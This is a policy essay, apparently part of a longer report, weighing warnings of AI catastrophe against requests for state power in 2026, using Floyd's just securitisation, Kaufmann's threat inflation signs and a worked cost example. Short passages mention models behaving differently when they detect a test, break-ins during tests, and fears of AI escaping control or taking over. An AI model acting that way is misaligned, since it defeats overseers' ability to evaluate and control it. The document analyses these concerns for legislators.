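Trump gave warnings of catastrophe little credit. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call for a slowdown, he accepted that AI needed some regulation but named no rules. He attributed the warnings to "negative forces" that he did not identify and said he did not want to lose America's lead over China, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two days later, ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported his claim that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI.

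He also said that the government already had the power to deal with AI threats, through the DPA and existing national security laws. Experts replied that nobody had tried these Cold War tools on frontier models, Phillips (2026) reported for Fox News in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. Their doubt is reasonable, because Congress designed the DPA to make companies produce more of something, and stopping a lab from training a model would require a different kind of order. On 19 September, Ma (2026) reported in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* that Trump had also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry.

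These remarks are compatible with Trump wanting power over AI, since by then his administration had already decided when two companies could sell their best models. It also used export controls, voluntary tests and government purchasing, in what Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described as a policy made without clear rules from Congress. A president who believes that current law is enough has no reason to ask Congress for more power, so legislators have no bill to limit or amend.

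### The dispute over Nvidia's chief executive

In November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia and returned less than two weeks later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had considered invoking the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make sure he got his job back, according to a Washington Post report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*. The Act gives a president no say over who runs a private company, but an administration official told The Washington Post that the government could have used it to push Nvidia into less profitable military work, which would have put pressure on the board.

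A Pentagon official denied that Hegseth, his deputy or the under secretary had made any such proposal, and the administration did not invoke the Act. If the report is accurate, officials considered using a supply law as a threat in a dispute that had nothing to do with supply or AI catastrophe. Reuters' sources said Trump and Vice President JD Vance became involved because they believed only Huang was protecting open-weight models.

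The reasons that officials gave for using these powers, or for declining to seek more, varied widely:

| Case | Stated reason | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, among other harms | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | Cyber defence and American dominance in AI | In force, with an unpublished framework |
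| Export controls on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Security fears about hacking ability | Public access restored after twenty days |
| DPA money for refineries and pipelines, 2026 | Energy supply as national defence | Continuing |
| Trump's rejection of stricter checks, September 2026 | Rivalry with China | No new power |
| Reported plan to use the DPA on Nvidia | None in public, and the Pentagon denies it | Not carried out |

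Only Biden's order relied openly on the fear that people could lose control of AI, and it was the first to end. The measures of June 2026 followed a more limited warning, about a hacking ability that Anthropic had already demonstrated. Trump used rivalry with China to argue against restraints, yet his order also promised to protect American technology from theft by adversaries.

### Warnings that led to no law

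Research on emergency powers usually begins with governments that declared an emergency, so it leaves out the warnings that officials ignored. If two out of ten warnings led to lasting powers, a historian who studied only those two would find that lasting powers followed every time.

Governments have ignored many warnings about AI. Congress never created the licence that Sam Altman proposed in 2023, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The bill by Sanders and Casar has not moved since September 2026, when the Senate sent its version to the Commerce Committee. That could change, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January.

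The European Union went further and postponed rules it had already passed. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Von der Leyen's Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late and partly to reduce the burden on business.

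The amendment also tightened the law in one place by banning apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. European legislators thus delayed broad precautions against future harm but acted quickly on a harm that people were already suffering. The high-risk duties were never extraordinary measures, so postponing them did not reduce emergency powers. Still, a government relaxed its regulation of AI despite three years of warnings.

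### Similar language, different controls

Even when governments act, the same vocabulary can lead to very different kinds of control. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Guo and Zhang turned each set of texts into a network of terms. A program scanned the text 15 words at a time and recorded which terms appeared together. It linked two terms if they appeared together more often than chance would predict, measured on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means only ever together. For a few essential terms, such as "AI" and "safety", it also kept links based on frequency alone.

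Guo and Zhang then used three measures. The first is the share of other terms to which a term is linked. For example, the score of 0.388 for "risk" in the American texts is consistent with a network of 50 terms in which "risk" is linked to 19 of the other 49. The second gives extra weight to links with well-connected terms, and they used it to find the procedures through which a government acts. The third ranks the words most closely tied to "safety".

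| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan*, meaning both safety and security (0.286) |
| Terms at the core | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Words closest to "safety" | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

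Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale, the United States as a system whose risks each sector manages for itself, and China as a service whose providers must test, register and label what they produce to keep society stable. In their view, the three are regulating different things, so a shared commitment to "AI safety" may hide the lack of any real agreement.

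The European result rests on a reasonable amount of text, but the American one is fragile. The 15-word passage moves forward one word at a time, so a single use of a word falls into 15 passages. Guo and Zhang count exactly 15 passages for "robustness" and 15 for "reliability" in the American texts, so each word seems to appear only once. The finding that Americans understand safety as an engineering quality may come from a single sentence. By comparison, "health" has 975 passages in the European texts, or at least 65 uses, and "stability" has 135 in the Chinese texts, or about nine uses.

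Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts are not the same as enforcement and that their study covers a short period. The short period matters a great deal for the United States, because the NSA's classified test and the export controls came after the texts they studied. Both gave decisions about frontier models to security officials instead of the agencies that oversee schools, employers or banks. A country's institutions may shape its response to a warning, but the form of control in the United States changed within a year.

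## How to judge a warning that comes with a request for power

A legislator who hears a warning of AI catastrophe along with a request for power has to decide both how seriously to take the danger and whether to grant the power. These are separate decisions, because the requested power may be the wrong remedy for a real danger, or useful even if the warning is exaggerated. Scholars of security, foreign policy and environmental law have developed tests for both decisions, mostly without AI in mind.

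### When exceptional measures are justified

The Copenhagen School prefers ordinary politics to emergency measures but offers no way to tell a justified exception from an unjustified one. Rita Floyd, a scholar of international security, proposed one in *The Morality of Security* (2019). She adapted it from the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when people may go to war and how they may fight. Floyd is concerned with measures that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable, largely because of the harm or violence they risk. In *Symposium introduction*, written for a journal debate about the book, she lists eleven conditions:

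| Stage | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real and sufficiently probable threat to the survival or essential character of something |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under threat serves basic human needs |
| Starting | Right intention | Those who act sincerely mean to protect it |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good is greater than the expected harm |
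| Starting | Chance of success | Exceptional measures are more likely to work than less harmful ones |
| Conduct | Proportionality | The measures address only the threat that prompted them |
| Conduct | Necessity | The measures work, and aim to cause the least overall harm |
| Conduct | Discrimination | Officials respect core human rights, such as freedom from torture and arbitrary detention |
| Ending | Timing | The measures stop once the threat is gone, or at once if they were never justified |
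| Ending | Action | Leaders withdraw the measures immediately and, ideally, say so in public |
| Ending | Long-term aim | Leaders repair the damage, so that the emergency does not start again |

Floyd's example of a threat that could qualify is a pandemic of a highly lethal disease. Meeting the first five conditions permits a government to act but doesn't oblige it to, though it is obliged to end the measures. Floyd thinks a duty to act arises only when ordinary politics has failed to remove the threat, as she discusses in *The Duty to Secure*. By her own account, her standard is so high that perhaps no real case has ever met it.

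For AI, the hardest condition is the first, that the threat is real. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, objects that nobody can identify a real threat without judging capabilities and intentions, which are highly uncertain even between states. They are even more uncertain for a machine that nobody has built. Floyd partly answers this by tying permission to what the available evidence suggests, so a government can act rightly even if it turns out to be mistaken. This doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be.

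The four scholars who debated the book raised other difficulties. Ian Loader, a criminologist, points out that weighing evidence takes time, and that leaders in an emergency typically insist they have no time. They also tend to deny that they are doing anything exceptional. He would put more effort into making democratic politics good at handling danger. His point about time is a reason to set limits on a power before a crisis, which Congress can still do for AI.

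The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objects to Floyd's requirement that measures have a reasonable chance of success. The armed slave uprisings of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had no such chance, so Floyd would have to call them unjustified, yet people now regard them as heroic. The objection is persuasive for oppressed groups with no better option. Governments and companies can't rely on it, because it is fair to ask them to show that the power they want would work.

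Fiona de Londras, a law professor, raises the problem that Floyd's conditions may not apply to permanent laws, because these do not look like emergency measures. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the United Nations Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to disrupt terrorist financing, and those changes were meant to be permanent. This is the most important problem for AI, since most AI proposals would also become ordinary law. Paul Roe adds that a legislature can debate a bill slowly and properly and still pass a harmful law. Floyd replies that harm alone does not make a law an act of securitisation. That may be right as a definition, but people harmed by a law need protection whatever scholars call it. It is safer to examine any concentrated power in the same way, whether or not it comes with a declared emergency.

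### Signs of threat inflation

Floyd's first condition calls for a real threat, and Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, offers a way to spot an exaggerated one. He studied how President George W. Bush's administration persuaded most Americans in 2002 and 2003 that only a preventive war could deal with Iraq. Four signs, any of which is enough, separate threat inflation from ordinary caution:

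- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would consider plausible.
- The speaker assumes the worst on many questions that have little to do with one another.
- The speaker holds reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence.
- The reasoning is circular.

Kaufmann found all four in the case for war. For example, officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions. The government's own October 2002 intelligence estimate had concluded that he was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States unless provoked.

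The second sign is that an analyst reports the worst answer to every question. If five unrelated questions each have an even chance of a worrying answer, all five will turn out worrying only about 3% of the time, so an analyst who does this has probably chosen the answers. Bernie Sanders showed some of this tendency in a December 2026 speech when he linked recent outages to the fear that AI could escape human control.

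Discussions of AI can easily show the third and fourth signs. For example, someone might treat a failed safety test as proof that a model is dangerous, and a passed test as proof that it is hiding something. Models can behave differently when they detect a test, so the suspicion is not absurd. But the speaker needs separate evidence of concealment and should be able to describe a result that would be reassuring.

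The first sign is less useful for the largest claims about AI, because experts' estimates of the risk of extinction vary so widely that almost any estimate falls within their range. It works better for narrow claims, such as the claim that a particular model can break into a bank's computers.

Kaufmann also gave five reasons why public debate had not corrected the exaggerations: the administration changed the question from containing Iraq to preventing terrorism; it controlled the intelligence; presidents have unusual authority on foreign policy; the press, independent experts and the opposition failed to act as a check; and the attacks of 2001 had made people less sceptical. Ronald Krebs offered a competing explanation in *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005). Control of information has the clearest parallel in AI, since labs know far more than anyone else about their unreleased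 models, and the government keeps its own test of AI models' hacking ability classified.

Support from apparently independent experts is not a complete safeguard. Kaufmann describes how a book by the analyst Kenneth Pollack won over moderates and liberals who distrusted the administration. Pollack argued from seven past decisions that Saddam was too reckless to deter. Kaufmann found that most of the seven did not support the claim at all, which a legislator who had only counted endorsements would have missed.

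Interests can also explain which dangers people exaggerate. A chapter published by the Cato Institute argues that America's expansive foreign policies mainly benefit a few groups, which promote themselves by inflating threats, while the costs are spread so widely that few people organise against the policies. With AI, much of the pressure is probably to play dangers down. The costs of strict rules would fall on a handful of very rich companies, which gives them a strong reason to organise, and most of their lobbying so far has pushed for less regulation.

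### Precaution and its costs

A warning can pass Kaufmann's test and still be uncertain. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting before the science is settled, and its weak and strong forms lead to very different policies.

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in 1998, contains a stronger form that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

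The weak form easily supports incident reports and safety tests for AI, because their burden is small compared with the possible damage. It doesn't specify how much liberty or money to give up beyond that. Under the strong form, a lab could not train a powerful model until it had shown that the model would be safe. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further on superintelligence, since even proof of safety would not lift its ban.

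Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that approves medicines slowly protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. The same objection applies to concentrated control of AI. If an AI lab has to prove that its model will never cause a disaster, a future AI department should have to prove that no official will ever abuse its powers, though neither can provide such proof.

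Sunstein accepted extra caution about the worst outcomes, provided that people also count the dangers their precautions create. Counting them requires at least rough numbers.

### A worked example

A hypothetical disaster would cost $2 trillion and has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year, so its average cost is $10 billion a year. A government could create a central power that cuts the chance by 40%, which is worth $4 billion a year. The power would cost $1 billion a year to run, and a 1% yearly chance of an abuse that costs $200 billion would add an average of $2 billion a year.

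The government could instead spend the same $1 billion on a dispersed measure, such as helping many separate organisations strengthen their defences. This would cut the chance of disaster by only 30%, but the yearly chance of abuse would be just 0.2%.

| Option | Disaster losses avoided | Running cost | Average loss from abuse | Net result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central power, 1% chance of abuse | $4 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | +$1 billion |
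| Central power, 2% chance of abuse | $4 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | −$1 billion |
| Dispersed measure | $3 billion | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | +$1.6 billion |

The central power is worth having if the chance of abuse is 1%, but harmful on balance if it is 2%. The dispersed measure is better in both cases, even though it prevents fewer disasters.

Adding the central power to the dispersed measure would not be worthwhile either. The dispersed measure reduces the average loss from $10 billion to $7 billion, so a further 40% cut would save $2.8 billion, which is less than the $3 billion the central power costs. The relevant comparison is therefore with a country that has already taken the milder steps, not one that has done nothing.

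All of this depends on the 0.5%, which for a disaster that has never happened is a guess. An error by a factor of ten in either direction changes the answer:

| True yearly chance of disaster | Central power, 1% chance of abuse | Dispersed measure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −$2.6 billion | −$1.1 billion | Neither |
| 0.5% | +$1 billion | +$1.6 billion | Dispersed measure |
| 5% | +$37 billion | +$28.6 billion | Central power |

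The dispersed measure is the best single choice only if the chance of an AI catastrophe is between about 0.23% and 0.8%. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely, but the calculation is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. If two legislators accept every other figure here, but one puts the chance at 0.5% and the other at 5%, they will want different laws, and arguing about whether officials can be trusted will not resolve their disagreement.

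The method doesn't work for extinction. Suppose a government values each of the world's eight billion lives at $10 million, so that extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. Even if the yearly chance of extinction were one in ten million, cutting it by 40% would be worth $3.2 billion a year, slightly more than the central power costs. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in ten million from zero, so the method would let anyone justify the power by imagining a way for humanity to die out.

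The risk of abuse raises the same problem. A central power might become a permanent tyranny, which some people would consider almost as bad as extinction. If it lowered the chance of extinction by four in ten million but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five in ten million, it would do more harm than good, but no evidence could establish either number. Averages are also a poor guide when a single loss ends everything, because no later gains can make up for it. In such cases it makes more sense to ask which choice leaves people able to discover and correct a mistake.

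### Six questions

Floyd's conditions, Kaufmann's signs and the worked example together suggest a short list of questions for anyone who hears a warning and a request for power:

- How likely is the danger, how soon could it come, and what evidence for this does not depend on the word of whoever wants the power?
- Would the power act on the danger described, at the point where that danger begins?
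- How much would it add to measures that leave control in more hands?
- Who outside the body that holds the power can see its decisions and overturn them?
- When does the power end if nobody votes to renew it?
- What result, by what date, would show that the warning was wrong?

The list leaves out motive because outsiders can rarely check what a minister or chief executive sincerely intends, and the next person to hold the power may intend something else. Floyd does make sincerity a condition, partly to stop people from using an emergency for their own benefit, and so she omits the just war tradition's requirement of a legitimate authority. The question about outside checks covers this danger more reliably. The capture test covers whether a rule favours the company that asked for it.

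### The questions applied to three proposals

Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 is an outline, the Sanders–Casar bill is a draft law, and the unpublished White House framework for reviewing models before release is already government policy. An outline has fewer details to get wrong, so Amodei's plan may look better here than it would as a statute.

#### Evidence

The narrowest warning, about hacking, has the best evidence, because models have demonstrated the ability and several governments and companies have examined it. The framework grew out of this concern. Amodei's plan also covers biological weapons and loss of control. The break-ins during tests in 2026 support part of the concern about loss of control, but they do not show that a model would try to keep power. A critic's agreement also counts for more than an ally's. Karpf thinks Amodei should not set the industry's pace, but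 agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely.

The bill relies on the largest claim, that superintelligence could disempower humanity. Cappelletti quotes one of its supporters, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who believes an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. His view deserves attention because he works close to the technology and was speaking against his employer's apparent commercial interest, but it is a judgement about systems that do not yet exist.

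#### Fit between danger and power

Amodei's waiting period and the proposed power to block models would apply inside the labs, where a loss of control would begin, but not inside foreign ones. Amodei also wants the United States to negotiate with China, and has welcomed a new hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents, but the hotline cannot slow AI development in either country.

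The bill has the same gap, which its sponsors try to close by making it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, export controls and work with allies. The definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. Sanders and Casar include systems that only match human abilities, whereas the Associated Press described the ban as covering systems that exceed them. Much current research could be legal under one definition and criminal under the other, so the ban fits the danger only if Congress settles the definition.

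A hacking test is well suited to the danger of hacking. But the framework is formally voluntary, so its effect on a reluctant company depends on pressure that no statute defines.

#### Less concentrated alternatives

Most of Amodei's plan could work without the power to block models, which is the part that concentrates power most. Congress could first require risk assessments, outside tests and incident reports, and keep companies liable for harm. It could then ask how much more safety the power to block models would add. The case for that power is strongest for dangers that could become irreversible inside a lab, because reporting an incident afterwards would be too late.

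A milder alternative to the bill is a ban that lapses once independent tests show that developers can control such systems. The bill's sponsors would reply that if a test is wrong, everyone might die. That is a serious argument if the danger is as likely as Scholz thinks, but if it is much less likely, the risks of a permanent ban matter more.

A voluntary agreement that concentrates less power already exists. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September 2026. It gives no official new power, but it also includes no way to enforce the companies' promises.

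#### Outside checks

The framework does worst on this question because its text is secret. Officials showed it only to selected companies, which generally did not include smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked for its release. They argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

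The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. Officials cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, material that other laws protect and privileged internal documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that they refused despite having reached an agreement with the group in September.

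A judge can examine those exemptions, so the framework is subject to some outside checks. But a lawsuit over documents is a slow way to learn the rules, and it does not let a company appeal a decision made under them.

Amodei's plan and the bill would both start with a public vote in Congress, which is a considerable advantage. Amodei wants a defined procedure for blocking a model. That procedure would be a real check only if the law also gave companies a quick court appeal and required the agency to publish its reasons, with any dangerous technical details removed. The bill's advisory board would be more useful if the department had to answer its objections in public.

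#### Expiry

None of the three has a firm end date for its main power. The bill's pause would end when the new department was ready, but its ban would be permanent. The framework could end with the next administration or quietly continue.

An end date matters because small yearly risks add up. A power with a 1% yearly chance of abuse has about an 18% chance of at least one abuse in twenty years. Making Congress renew the power every three years would give legislators a regular occasion to discover an abuse, though it would not stop one in the second year. But a useful safeguard could lapse because of an unrelated budget dispute, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. Congress could reduce that risk by holding the renewal vote well before the deadline.

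#### What would show the warning wrong

Amodei comes closest to an answer. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no test result that would persuade it. His September warning about AI agents taking over the internet covered a period of six months to a year. It applied only if companies did not give more time to safeguards, so a 2027 without such a takeover would not settle whether he was right.

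The bill's sponsors do not say what result would lead them to lift the ban. Under the framework, the public cannot see the test, the threshold or the scores. The government could keep the test secret and still publish how many models it had reviewed, how many it had found dangerous and whether outside experts later agreed.

Amodei or a future agency could make such claims easier to check by recording specific predictions. An agency might predict, for instance, that within a year a model will be able to complete a certain attack on a copy of an electric utility's network without human help. Independent evaluators could test whether a model could do this when the year was up. If the predictions kept failing, legislators would have a reason to narrow the power.

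### The same test for people who dismiss the warnings

Someone who says there is no danger is also making a claim about the evidence, and people act on that claim. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle about a thousand times lower than its engineers did. If the engineers were right, the managers' estimate was as misleading as an exaggerated warning would have been.

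Kaufmann's signs also apply to people who dismiss warnings. They may assume the best on every unrelated question, or demand proof of danger while accepting a company's assurance of safety. Their reasoning can also be circular, as when someone argues that AI leaders must be lying because they profit from fear, and that they must profit from fear because they keep warning.

Some measures against a catastrophe can be worth taking even if it is unlikely. In the invented example, the disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year, and the dispersed measure is still worth its cost. To reject that measure as too costly, a critic would need good reason to put the yearly chance below about 0.23%.

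The absence of an AI catastrophe so far also proves little. If the yearly chance were 0.5%, three years would pass without one 98.5% of the time, so both sides should have expected this.

Some people who dismiss the warnings meet this standard better than others. Trump called the risks a hoax and offered no way to test the claim, although his own administration had restricted two companies' models because of what they might do. Mokhtar El Louadi gave reasons that people could check, such as his claim that AI played no part in AI research. Some of those reasons no longer hold, which weakens his conclusion but shows why it is useful to give reasons that can be checked.

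Narayanan and Kapoor did better. Their forecast for the 2024 elections could have been wrong but proved correct, and the organisation they helped found will test for early signs of a sudden take-off, even though they do not expect one.
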